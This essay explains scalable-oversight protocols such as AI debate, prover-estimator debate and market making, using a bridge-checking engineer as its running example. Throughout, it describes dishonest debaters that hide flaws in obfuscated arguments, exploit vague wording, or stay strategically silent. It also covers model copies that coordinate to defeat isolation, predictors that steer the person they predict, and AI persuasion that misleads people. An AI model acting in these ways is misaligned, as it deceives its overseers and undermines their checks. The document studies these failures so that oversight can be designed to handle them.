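If all four always hold, every flawed argument meets a successful objection, so an argument is sound when no objection remains, but each of the four can fail.

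**Does a recognisable objection exist?** Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* starts from Stuart Armstrong's conjecture that if an outcome is terrible by human standards, someone could explain to a person why. Demski extends this to arguments, proposing that every bad argument has an explanation of what is wrong with it, because an argument that nobody could ever fault would hardly count as bad.

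An objection can defeat a claim without proving the opposite. Suppose the defender asserts that Plato ate fish two days before he met Socrates. Nobody can show that he ate something else, but the challenger can point out that the defender has no evidence, which is reason enough not to accept the claim.

Expert knowledge is a harder case. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they can't, in reasonable time, write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Their confidence may come from having seen many similar problems. A bridge inspector might rightly distrust a type of connection because it has caused trouble before, yet be unable to convince someone without that experience.

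The challenger may miss a flaw in the argument because it is weaker than the defender, as Chen and colleagues warn. Even a challenger as strong as the defender may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to locate the wrong step, as happens with obfuscated arguments.

Sometimes an argument misleads even though no single step is wrong. In the physics debates, Barnes and colleagues saw dishonest debaters split a problem up misleadingly and then make only true claims about the parts. For the bridge, the defender could prove that the hangers withstand wind and traffic and never mention corrosion. A challenger that only tests the steps would find no error. Barnes and Christiano later let debaters contest whether the claims, taken together, support the conclusion.

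A challenger may not raise a flaw it has noticed. Demski quotes an example from Vojtech Kovarik in which a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater speaks up if a confused judge means a draw, but does better to say nothing if it means that both sides lose. Kovarik concluded that rewards should keep the two sides fully opposed, because any result that hurts or helps both gives them a reason to overlook each other's flaws.

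Demski imagines a person who asks an AI system for a short delivery route and, without checking the distance, approves any route the system calls "peaceful" or "democratic". Demski's proposal depends on such a person recognising the mistake once somebody explains it well.

Experiments give this some support. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people judged factual claims after hearing either two opposed AI advisers or one. Debate improved accuracy by 10% overall over a single adviser. The gain was 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7% for sceptics, who had initially misjudged the claims. A true objection therefore seems to have less effect on the overseers who most need it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic errors by human judges as an unsolved problem.

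Upholding false objections is also harmful, because sound arguments then rarely reach the point where no objection remains. A challenger that is rewarded for every objection the engineer upholds will learn to raise false objections that are convincing.

### What silence is worth for the bridge

The premises usually hold only some of the time, so silence changes the probability that an argument is sound without settling the matter. Suppose the engineer gives the bridge argument an 80% chance of being sound before the challenger reads it. A sound argument still draws an objection 10% of the time, and the engineer wrongly upholds it. Call a flaw exposed if the challenger raises an objection to the flawed argument and the engineer upholds it. If this happens with probability *e*, then

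P(sound, given silence) = (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × (1 − *e*)).

The table applies this to 1,000 arguments, of which 800 are sound.

| Flaws exposed | Sound arguments that meet silence | Flawed arguments that meet silence | Chance that an argument is sound after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 720 | 20 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 720 | 100 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 720 | 180 | 0.80 |

In the last row, the challenger is as likely to object to a sound argument as to a flawed one, so its silence leaves the engineer's confidence unchanged at 80%. To reach 99%, the engineer would need a challenger that exposes more than 96% of flaws.

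Exposure rates that high are hard to achieve because exposing a flaw requires four things to go right. Suppose a recognisable objection exists for 85% of flaws, the challenger finds 85% of those objections and raises 85% of the ones it finds, and the engineer upholds 85% of the ones it raises. Only 52% of flaws are then exposed.

The engineer can estimate the rate by planting flaws, but the planted flaws have to resemble those the defender produces. Suppose nine in ten planted flaws are arithmetic slips and the rest are misreadings of the building code. A challenger that catches every slip and no misreading scores 90%, which seems to justify a probability of 0.97 that an argument is sound when the challenger doesn't object. If the defender's own errors are all misreadings, the challenger misses all of them. The lack of an objection should then lower the engineer's confidence slightly, from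 0.80 to 0.78, because the challenger sometimes objects to sound arguments but never to these flawed ones.

Because the calculation averages over the flaws that the engineer expects, it gives no soundness guarantee.

### More challengers with the same blind spots

Adding challengers can raise the exposure rate. Suppose each one exposes half of all flaws and wrongly defeats one sound argument in ten. If they err independently, a flawed argument gets past three challengers only one time in eight.

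Challengers built from the same model are unlikely to make independent errors. In the 2020 discussion, Demski warned that agreement between two debaters is weak evidence when both are the same neural network, because they may give the same answer long before they have learned the right one. Adding randomness might not help for long, since training could make the network insensitive to it.

Suppose that half of all flaws lie in a shared blind spot. Each challenger objects to arguments with these flaws 10% of the time, no more often than to sound arguments, and exposes 90% of the other flaws. A single challenger still exposes half of all flaws on average, so testing one challenger would not reveal the difference.

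| Challengers, all silent | Chance of soundness if they err independently | Chance of soundness with a shared blind spot | Sound arguments that get past all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 81% |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 73% |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 59% |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.89 | 35% |

If the challengers share a blind spot, the probability never rises above 0.89, however many of them stay silent. The second challenger catches nearly all the visible flaws that the first one missed, and later challengers catch almost no more. They still raise false objections, so ten challengers together reject about two-thirds of sound arguments.

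An engineer who treated the ten copies as independent would put the chance of a flaw at less than one in a thousand, when it was really one in nine. A single challenger with different training, or a human specialist in building codes, could be more useful than the other nine copies if they can spot the kind of flaw that all ten miss.

### Demski's game

Demski's game is meant to make debaters speak up only when they have a real objection. One AI system makes a proposal, and the two sides take turns until neither has more to say or the debate stops at random. After each turn, the person judges the new statement assuming that nobody will refute it. If the statement appears to defeat the one before it, the debater who made it gets 1 point and the other side loses 2. Conceding or saying something unconvincing scores 0.

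In Demski's example, a person asks what to do with a $100 bill. The first system suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may soon have to move to a flat that bans pets, and suggests doughnuts for the office. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts. The second then concedes, by which point each side has won one point and lost two.

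The larger penalty is meant to discourage lying. Let *p* be the chance that the debate stops after a given turn. A debater who makes a false objection gains 1 point at once. If the debate goes on, an honest opponent refutes the objection and the debater loses 2. The expected score is 1 − 2(1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. This is negative if *p* is below one half, so the debater should then concede, which scores 0. If the penalty were only 1 point, the expected score would be *p*, and lying would always be better than conceding because the debate might stop before the opponent could reply.

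Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by lying while the other is honest. Demski points out that the game may have other equilibria. Suppose every statement, true or false, has some reply that would fool the person. A debater who exposes a real flaw gains 1 point but loses 2 if the opponent replies with a convincing falsehood. If such a reply is more than 50% likely, the debater does better by conceding to a claim it knows is false.

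When two debaters fall silent early, an overseer would have trouble telling why. They may be honest, and the second side has nothing to add because the first proposal is good, or they may be wary, in which case the proposal may be terrible. Early silence also leaves little material for training the systems to argue well in long disputes.

### Disputes that might never end

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the scoring mattered less than whether arguments end. If every false statement has a refutation, and some true statements have none, an honest debater will eventually make a statement that the other side cannot answer. If the debate is long enough to reach that statement, the honest side has the last word and honesty is the only equilibrium, even under ordinary zero-sum scoring.

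In the worst case, every statement has a convincing reply. True and false statements then look alike within the debate, because both can be attacked and defended forever. Shah argued that no way of scoring the judge's decisions could make honesty the only equilibrium here. He expected that either the first side would say something and the second would concede, or whoever spoke last would win.

Demski agreed and added a note to the post, conceding that a human judge cannot tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one if a dishonest debater can argue forever, and that the post gives little reason to prefer its scoring. Demski did not accept that some true statements are safe from convincing attack, and preferred to assume only that misleading replies are harder to find than honest ones, at least during training.

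That weaker assumption is less useful to an engineer who stops checking when no objection remains. It might hold for today's challengers but fail for a stronger one that can find a misleading reply to anything. That challenger would always have another objection to a sound design, and a flawed design would pass whenever the defender replied last.

A dispute over even a simple truth can go on forever if the rules let debaters change the subject. In an example from the same exchange, one player says that 2 + 2 = 4 and breaks the sum into smaller steps. The other ignores the steps and argues that 2 + 2 = 5, because 2 + 3 = 6 and 2 is one less than 3. When asked to defend 2 + 3 = 6, this player can offer another false sum of the same kind, and so on. Shah would make each side attack a particular step of the other's argument. If the honest player's argument has finitely many steps, every attack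 then brings the dispute closer to a step that the judge can check.

### Cross-examining copies

A defender can also exhaust the challenger's objections by being vague. Barnes and colleagues describe a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, floating in a full tub. The dishonest debater says that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, "its displacement increases", and the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the tub overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the tub overflow, but the displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater waits to see which part the challenger attacks, then adopts the meaning that makes that part true.

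Cross-examination forces the debater to choose a meaning in advance. The challenger asks a copy of the debater, as it was when it made the statement, whether "displacement" includes the air. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the challenger will attack. If copies usually say "only the ice", the challenger attacks the claim that the water spills over. If they usually say "ice and air", the challenger attacks the claim that displacement increases. If copies give different answers, the challenger shows the judge the contradiction.

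In theory, cross-examination makes debate much more powerful. Barnes and colleagues prove that it lets debaters of unlimited ability settle every problem in NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and includes problems whose solutions are too long for the judge to read. Like the theorem about PSPACE, this result assumes that an honest debater can find any flaw.

The method works only if the copies are isolated. A copy that can see the later rounds will give whichever answer suits the current attack, and copies that can exchange messages will coordinate their answers. The protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues also needs isolation, because the two sides generate its random numbers by adding their contributions. If one side contributes 0.3 and the other side's copy can see it, that copy can contribute 0.6 to get 0.9, or choose any other result.

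For language models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest querying the same model again with the earlier messages removed from its input. This isolates the model only if it has no other memory, such as a shared file or a saved notebook it can write to. The rewinding method of Guan and colleagues has the same weakness.

The copies also have an incentive to get around the isolation, because they win by agreeing with one another while staying unpredictable to the opponent. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates lose unless they choose the same move but have no way to agree on it secretly. They suspect such a game has no equilibrium, so training on it might never stabilize.

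People cannot copy themselves, so Barnes and colleagues proposed teams of two for human debates. One partner leaves the room and later answers a question after reading the debate only up to the disputed statement. The opposing team tries to tell that answer from the one given by the partner who stayed. If it guesses correctly, it wins the debate. A commenter noticed that a team with less than an even chance of winning could demand this test at any point and win half the time by guessing.

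The challenger can reveal its plans by asking a question. If it asks about the air only when it plans to attack the claim about displacement, the copy can tell which meaning to avoid. The challenger could hide its plans by asking about every ambiguous term in every debate, but this would take many more questions.

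## Flaws that no challenger can locate

Cross-examination stops a debater from changing what a statement means after the other side attacks it. It doesn't help when nobody knows which statement is wrong, not even the debater who made it. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in their physics debates after changing the rules to deal with vagueness, evasion and looping, and they reported that they had no fix for it.

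### Obfuscated arguments

In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither can find the error. The argument has a few wrong steps among so many correct ones that searching for them would take too long. The honest debater can only answer that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

The physics questions involved objects such as icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Barnes and Christiano drew the dishonest arguments as trees, in which each claim depends on the claims below it. At the early branches they couldn't tell which half of a tree contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it without reading every claim. As far as they could tell, a debater could build an argument like this for every physics question they had studied. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes said the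 team had not tested this systematically, so the finding rests on the experience of a small group.

Honest arguments turned out to be long too, which makes them harder for a judge to tell apart from dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano expanded less than half of each of two honest trees, and each already had around 30 claims. The two sides hardly disagreed about the claims at the bottom of these trees. The widest gap was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

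The judge also cannot detect a dishonest argument by asking whether anyone would have used it to reach the conclusion. Experts take shortcuts based on intuition, and an honest expert has to replace those shortcuts with explicit steps that the judge can follow. The resulting argument may look as unnatural as the dishonest one.

### How to hide a flaw

In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. It then argues that the subclaim is true and that the answer follows from it, and defends each of these two claims by repeating the process.

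They also give a version in formal logic, where "if X then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. The debater has to defend a false claim F, using unrelated statements A, B and C that neither side can check and that are each equally likely to be true or false. It defends F with "A" and "if A then F". It then supports "A" with "if B then A" and "if (if B then A) then A", and uses C in the same way to support "if A then F". Exactly one of the resulting four claims is false.

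| The facts | The false claim |
|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | If B then A |
| A is false, B is false | If (if B then A) then A |
| A is true, C is true | If C then (if A then F) |
| A is true, C is false | If (if C then (if A then F)) then (if A then F) |

The challenger knows that F is false, so it knows that one of the four claims must be false too. To say which one, it would have to know about A, B and C. Each further round doubles the number of claims but leaves only one false, so after ten rounds the challenger would have to find one false claim among 1,024.

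### The factors of RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers made by multiplying two large primes. Quick tests can show that such a number isn't prime without finding its factors. In their example, neither debater can find the factors.

The honest debater says that RSA-2048 has prime factors, and supports this with a test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says that the number has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, choosing X so that the two statements seem equally likely. The honest debater knows that at least one statement is false but can't tell which. If it could reliably tell, it could factor RSA-2048 by repeatedly narrowing the range.

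The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the proof, that some step must be wrong but it doesn't know which. If the judge follows either argument down to a single statement, one side calls that statement correct and the other says it has a small chance of being wrong.

Barnes and Christiano don't believe this example would defeat debate. The honest debater might convince the judge that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number. The lack of a known error would then be good evidence for the proof but no evidence for the claims about X. They worry more about arguments without such an obvious difference in difficulty, and point out that mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

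### Why both defaults fail

The silence rule needs a challenger that can find the objection, which is impossible when nobody can locate the flaw. Suppose two arguments for a bridge each have 1,024 steps, and one is sound while the other has a single flaw that nobody can locate. In both cases the challenger says that something is wrong somewhere and picks a step at random for the engineer to check. The sound argument always passes this check, and the flawed one passes 1,023 times in 1,024. An engineer who was 80% confident that an argument was sound should therefore be 80.02% confident after it passes.

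If the engineer accepts every argument that nobody has refuted, they will almost always accept one with a flaw that no challenger can locate. Rejecting every argument that a challenger calls suspicious would also mean rejecting sound ones, because a challenger can call an argument suspicious without giving evidence.

A reader suggested that the honest debater could start a separate debate about whether the argument looks obfuscated. Barnes thought this was the obvious next step, but warned that an expert's reasons may come from intuition about physics problems, which the judge can't check.

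Another reader proposed that both sides write out their whole argument at the start, so that each can quote the other's unsupported statements. Barnes agreed that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write out. Barnes and Christiano note that with enough time to write everything out, a model trained to imitate a human checker could read it all, and no debate would be needed.

Flaws that no challenger can locate greatly reduce what we can expect from debate. The theorems about PSPACE and NEXP assume debaters of unlimited ability. Barnes and Christiano conclude that with realistic debaters, the judge can trust only answers to questions in a smaller class called MA. These are roughly the questions whose answers have a proof short enough for a checker to read in full and verify, using random numbers if necessary. Iterated amplification has a similar weakness, because someone may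 split a question into parts that the model can't answer.

### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) replace the challenger with an estimator, which has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true but doesn't have to find the flaw. They compare this to code review, where guessing where bugs are likely to be is easier than finding one.

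The defender, which they call the prover, decides how to split its claim and which part to discuss next. The debate runs as follows:

1. The defender answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator states the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The defender says whether that probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator states how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
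4. A trusted random draw picks one combination using those probabilities, and an agreed rule turns it into a verdict on the claim. The two sides receive their scores for the round.
5. The defender picks one subclaim. The estimator's probability for it carries over, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. After a fixed number of splits, the overseer judges the last claim directly, and this judgement replaces the random draw.

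For the last claim, a copy of the defender that has not seen any of the debate supplies the underlying facts. The protocol therefore needs the same isolation as cross-examination.

In each round the defender scores *w* × *s* × (*v* − *p*), and the estimator scores the negative of that. Here *p* is the estimator's earlier probability for the claim, and *v* is 1 if the verdict is "true" and 0 if it is "false". The defender sets *s* to +1 by calling *p* too low, to −1 by calling it too high, and to 0 by accepting it. The stake *w* is 1 in the last round, and each earlier round's stake is the next round's divided by ρ, which the designers fix in advance. The defender also gets an opening payment if a random draw from the estimator's first probability agrees with its answer. With *d* splits, this payment is 1/ρ^(*d*+1).

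For example, a bridge argument has 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and the defender splits it into ten parts and then into single steps. The estimator gives the whole argument a 0% probability of being right. It assigns equal probability to each of the ten parts being the only wrong one. Each part is then 90% likely to be right, but every random draw of which parts are right and wrong includes a wrong part, which is consistent with the 0%.

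The defender picks a part. The estimator now gives a 90% chance that all ten steps in it are correct and a 10% chance that exactly one is wrong, so each step is 99% likely to be correct. The defender picks a step and says that 99% is too low. It gains 0.01 if the engineer finds the step correct, which happens 99 times in 100, and loses 0.99 otherwise. On average it gains nothing, even though the estimator never located the flaw.

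### What the theorem promises

The theorem assumes that a truthful defender can answer every subclaim correctly and that its argument meets a stability assumption, which limits how much small errors in the subclaims can matter. The defender's expected score is then at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever the estimator does and however much computing power it has. An estimator that lies must either tell the truth at some point or face the overseer in the last round. Because the stakes keep rising, it then loses more than it gained earlier.

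The other half of the theorem is that, for any defender, some estimator holds the defender's average score to at most *P*/ρ^(*d*+1) + η. *P* is the share of questions that the defender answers correctly, and η is a margin that a larger estimator can make smaller. The estimator's size grows in proportion to *q* × 2^(3*q*) × *n* × *d*²/η², where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split and *n* is the length of the question. Each use of the defender's own model counts as one operation.

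A defender that has to commit to its strategy before the estimator responds therefore does best by answering nearly all questions correctly.

The factor 2^(3*q*) is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the defender has to split each claim into only a few subclaims. The theorem also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. The procedure in the proof needs the true answers, so developers can't run it in practice and would have to rely on training to find the estimator.

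The guarantee holds on average over many questions. The scores reward correct answers in training, but they don't show that the verdict on any one bridge is correct.

### Arguments that depend on every step

The stability assumption quantifies how fragile an argument is. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion flips with a probability of at most ρ × ε when the correct answer to each subclaim flips with a probability of at most ε. This bound must hold for every ε, even if the flips occur in the most damaging pattern.

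Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of asking whether most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4, but far fewer errors would overturn a bare majority.

| Argument | What would overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of studies support the drug, and the majority decides | A quarter of the supporting studies are wrong | 4 |
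| 50 of 99 studies support the drug, and the majority decides | Any one of the 50 is wrong | 50 |
| Ten parts of a bridge argument all have to hold | Any one part is wrong | 10 |

When an argument is too fragile for the protocol, the estimator can do better by calling it false even though it is sound. Suppose the 100-step bridge argument is flawless, the designers have set ρ to 4, and the estimator lies by stating the same probabilities as before. If it were honest, it would lose the opening payment of 1/64, or about 0.016. By lying, it avoids that payment and loses only 0.01 in the last round, when the engineer finds the step correct.

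Setting ρ to 10 removes this incentive, because the opening payment falls to 0.001. But then telling the truth earns the defender almost nothing. Picking a step at random would find the one wrong step in a flawed argument once in a hundred debates, so the protocol no longer has an advantage over random picking.

When an argument isn't stable, the protocol may reject a true claim, but it doesn't reward false ones, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that stability matters for usefulness and not for safety. They also show how to make a fragile argument stable by supporting each basic claim with many pieces of independent evidence and taking a majority vote. If five tests of the steel are each right 90% of the time and fail independently, the majority is right 99% of the time. If all five used the same faulty gauge, the majority is still right only 90% of the time. The protocol can't detect this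 shared fault, so a designer who relies on voting needs the evidence to be independent for the protocol to be safe.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring a Lean proof for subclaims that are as exact as a mathematical proof, and keeping debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

### Barnes's objections

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol to other AI safety researchers in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. In the comments, Beth Barnes praised the mathematics but didn't think it should change people's views much on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also called the paper's title a bit misleading.

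Barnes said that the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020. She had always seen the problem as one of completeness, since a judge can already be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She wanted a way to accept honest arguments that look just like obfuscated ones. She read the stability assumption as ruling out any argument in which errors can add up, including a proof that needs every step. The definition of ρ-stability is looser, because it lets errors grow by a factor of ρ at each split, but the protocol still doesn't help with an argument that needs every step.

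Irving agreed with her first comment and added that most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. The researcher Jacob Pfau questioned whether the result was such a small step. Pfau thought most people who knew about obfuscated arguments hadn't realised that these arguments threaten only completeness, and that those people should change their minds significantly.

Barnes saw two ways the problem might be manageable. Obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, for instance because honest debaters can usually find a short and stable argument. She acknowledged that the honest side in her experiments might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence. Alternatively, someone may design a protocol that can tell whether the debaters would know where to look for a flaw if there was one. In the RSA example, they would know where to look in the proof about the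 test but not in the claims about factors.

Pfau suggested testing how often stable arguments exist. Two debaters would see a textbook proof and argue about whether it uses a certain theorem, while the judge would not see the proof. The arguments would have to draw on a sense of what makes a proof natural, and Pfau was unsure what independent evidence for that would look like.

Another commenter asked what happens if the defender knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes two systems with the same abilities, such as two copies of one model, and that a stronger or very different defender could make arguments the estimator can't handle. In the 100-step example with ρ set to 10, a defender that knows the wrong step can always steer away from it and earn 0.01, ten times what it would earn by telling the truth. An engineer who relies on a weaker estimator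 to check a stronger system has this problem.

### A limit on any such protocol

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler protocol that works for the same stable arguments. The defender splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the challenger then shows that the argument is too fragile, by calculating that its ρ is above the agreed limit, the defender loses at once. Otherwise the challenger picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities it calculates from the argument's structure, and the process repeats until the overseer can judge the claim.

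In the drug example, the challenger picks one of the supporting studies at random. If the defender has lied about the majority, at least a quarter of those studies don't support the drug, so the challenger has at least a one in four chance of picking a false claim. In general, a single debate catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 5 levels of splitting, that probability is 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 debates would give a 99% chance of catching the defender. If each split produced 99 subclaims, checking everything would mean judging about 9.5 billion claims.

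This guarantee holds for each question separately. An honest defender of a stable argument always wins if it can solve the subclaims, and the challenger doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. Honesty is the best strategy for each side, whatever the other does. These properties make the protocol much closer to what the engineer wants from a stopping rule than an average over many questions would be.

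It also stops a challenger from abusing the rule "reject whatever looks suspicious", since the challenger has to demonstrate the fragility with a calculation. But a true claim that 50 of 99 studies support still loses. Li and colleagues defend this by arguing that people should distrust an argument that depends on many uncertain judgements all being right. That seems fair for a review of drug studies, but less fair for a bridge, where a chain of necessary steps may be the only argument available.

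Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if the systems can learn about human judgement only by asking for it. Even with an honest challenger, the number of questions must grow in proportion to ρ^*d*. For a bridge argument with 1,000 necessary steps, split by ten three times, that means 10 × 10 × 10 questions, as many as there are steps. The limit might not apply to a protocol that could use the inner workings of human judgement, as some classical proof systems use those of computations, but Li and colleagues consider that implausible for people.

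### A first test with language models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to carry out prover-estimator debate. They describe their study as the first complete test of this method. The Llama models debated multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long, and stronger commercial models took the place of the human judge.

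The training didn't work. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and the defender's average score was mostly negative or close to zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims drifted away from the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50% even though it could read the passage.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between what the game rewards and what training can teach, and don't regard it as a refutation of the protocol. They say that small models alone don't explain the failure, but their experiment can't establish that, since the largest model had only 8 billion parameters and took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. The estimator even had an easier task than in the theory, because the judge labelled the subclaims along the way instead of only the last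 one. The debates were also short, and Guan and Hou didn't plant hidden flaws or measure obfuscation, so the experiment didn't test the problem that the protocol was designed to solve.

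## Stopping when the overseer's opinion no longer changes

Even when nobody can find a flaw in the bridge argument, the engineer can notice whether new arguments still change their mind. The simplest rule is to stop once several messages in a row have not changed the engineer's opinion. But those messages may have been weak, and a stronger argument that nobody made could still have changed it. Evan Hubinger's 2020 proposal, *AI safety via market making*, addresses this by training a model to look for the arguments that would change a person's opinion the most.

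### How market making works

Hubinger uses two models. The predictor estimates what a person will think at the end of the process, and the trader writes arguments meant to change that estimate. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the hangers are strong enough, training works like this:

1. The predictor states the probability that the person will finally say yes.
2. The trader writes whatever statement it expects to move this probability furthest, in either direction.
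3. The predictor takes the statement into account and gives a new probability.
4. The models repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probability stops changing or they reach a limit on the number of rounds.
5. The person reads all the trader's statements and gives an opinion.
6. Training rewards the predictor for having been close to that opinion, and the trader for how far each statement moved the prediction.

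Suppose the predictor starts at 70%. The trader points out the lower steel strength in the specification, and the prediction drops to 20%. The trader then produces the amendment that raised the steel grade, and the prediction rises to 85% and stays there. After enough training on similar questions, the predictor should account for both arguments without being shown them and start near 85%. Developers then discard the trader and ask only the predictor.

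The name comes from prediction markets, where someone who can change the chance of an event can profit by betting first and changing it afterwards. If such people are trading and the price still doesn't move, they probably have no profitable way left to change the event's chance. Similarly, a prediction that the trader can't shift should already account for every argument the trader could make, including those it never made. Hubinger therefore aims for the opinion a person would hold after hearing all the arguments, whereas a debate presents only the best case for two positions. The test relies on the trader to find the argument that matters, so it is weaker than stable status in formal argumentation, where a program checks every listed possibility.

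### Why each model must care only about its current step

AI safety researchers call a model myopic if it maximizes only its reward for the current step. A trader that maximized its total reward could release its information in tiny pieces and collect a reward for each. Paul Christiano had found this weakness in an earlier scheme by Katja Grace, which pays a liar whenever the liar's information changes the buyer's mind. A myopic trader gains nothing by holding information back, so it presents together everything that moves the overseer's opinion in the same direction.

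Releasing information slowly would also defeat the stopping rule. If each statement moves the prediction by only one percentage point, the prediction looks settled long before the trader has run out of things to say.

The predictor has to be myopic too, because a prediction can influence the opinion it is about. A predictor that optimized for later steps could learn to steer the person towards an opinion that is easy to predict.

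Hubinger expects this kind of myopia to be easier to verify than the kind debate needs, because a checker only has to find out whether a model plans over several steps, not how far ahead it plans. The proposed check relies on tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, and Hubinger admitted that nobody knew whether the check would work.

### Settled opinions that are wrong

An opinion can stop changing for reasons unrelated to the evidence. A commenter on the proposal imagined a trader whose first message persuades the person to ignore all later ones. The prediction would then stay the same however good the later arguments were.

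Another commenter imagined asking someone in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea, which people still disagree about after centuries of argument. If the process stopped after a fixed number of rounds, the answer might depend mostly on what that person already believed. Hubinger would stop only when the predictions converge, but couldn't say what the predictor would do with a question that takes longer to settle than any in its training.

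False arguments may also be more convincing than true ones. Hubinger hoped to limit this by letting the trader cross-examine saved copies of itself. But Hubinger was unsure that even a perfect prediction of the person's final opinion would be a good answer, because an incorrect argument might still be the most convincing after the person had heard every reply to it.

Experiments on persuasion make this worry more serious. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change participants' views on British policy questions. The AI systems moved opinions further than champion debaters who had researched the questions in advance. Among participants who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

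The number of checkable claims that a persuader made predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones. The share of its claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that it had lied or made things up. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI system to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

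Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI systems' average effect had also shrunk from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9, so participants mostly did not keep the opinions they held when the conversations ended.

These experiments don't test Hubinger's proposal, because the conversations had only one persuader, whereas market making rewards the trader for overturning its own earlier statements. But they suggest that an engineer's steady 90% confidence could come from the defender's speed and skill, regardless of the condition of the hangers.

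### How much the person must follow

The person also has to do more in market making than in debate. Rohin Shah pointed out in the comments that a debate judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better. In market making, the person has to reach the right conclusion from the trader's statements without trusting the trader.

Shah compared the two methods on the task of adding up *N* numbers when each statement may add only two. Debaters can keep halving the list, so their transcript grows only with log *N*. A market-making transcript grows with *N*, because the person has no reason to believe the trader's claim about the sum of half the list and has to add up every number. More generally, debate can solve problems in the complexity class PSPACE, while market making can solve only those in NP, whose solutions are easy to check once written out.

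Hubinger replied that the trader could quote the predictor's own answers to smaller questions. If the predictor is right about every list of fewer than 1,024 numbers, the trader can quote the predictor's sums for the two halves of a 1,024-number list, and the person only has to add them. The trader could earn a reward by correcting a wrong total, so a predictor that leaves the trader nothing to gain must give the right total from the start. Because the person can check single numbers directly, the same reasoning extends to lists of any length.

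Shah objected that the person would have to trust answers they can't verify, and these could be rubbish early in training. Each claim also has to rest on simpler ones. Otherwise the trader could support "8 − 5 = 2" with "2 + 5 = 8", and "2 + 5 = 8" with "8 − 5 = 2". Sums are easy to rank by simplicity, but an engineer may not know whether a question about corrosion is simpler than one about wind.

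In another of Shah's examples, the person has to estimate how many coins in a large set show heads. The trader reveals one coin at a time, and the person assumes that half of the unseen coins are heads, so each revealed coin moves the estimate by half a head. Suppose there are 1,000 coins and 400 show heads. The estimate starts at 500, and after 20 randomly chosen coins it has only moved to about 498, which is still wrong by almost 100. Shah's own concern was that training might never settle on the truth, because the trader can always earn a little by revealing another random coin. Hubinger answered that a trader that chose its strategy for its effect on the predictor's training would not be myopic. Shah doubted that the proposed training would produce a trader that was myopic in this sense.

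### Market making with language models

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a simplified version with 16 language models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families. The predictor gave an answer, its reasons and a number between 0 and 1, and the trader argued for changing the number. The same model played both roles, and no person took part. The exchange ended when the last three numbers were within 0.2 of each other, or after ten judgements.

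The five question sets covered common misconceptions, everyday dilemmas, general knowledge and two kinds of moral judgement. Gho and colleagues compared each model's final answers with its first ones. The Qwen models gained 6 to 10 percentage points on average, depending on the question set. On misconceptions, the GPT models gained about 3 points and the Llama models 5, though most of the Llama gain came from the largest model. The GPT and Llama models gained less than 2 points on three other sets and lost about 1 point on questions about justice.

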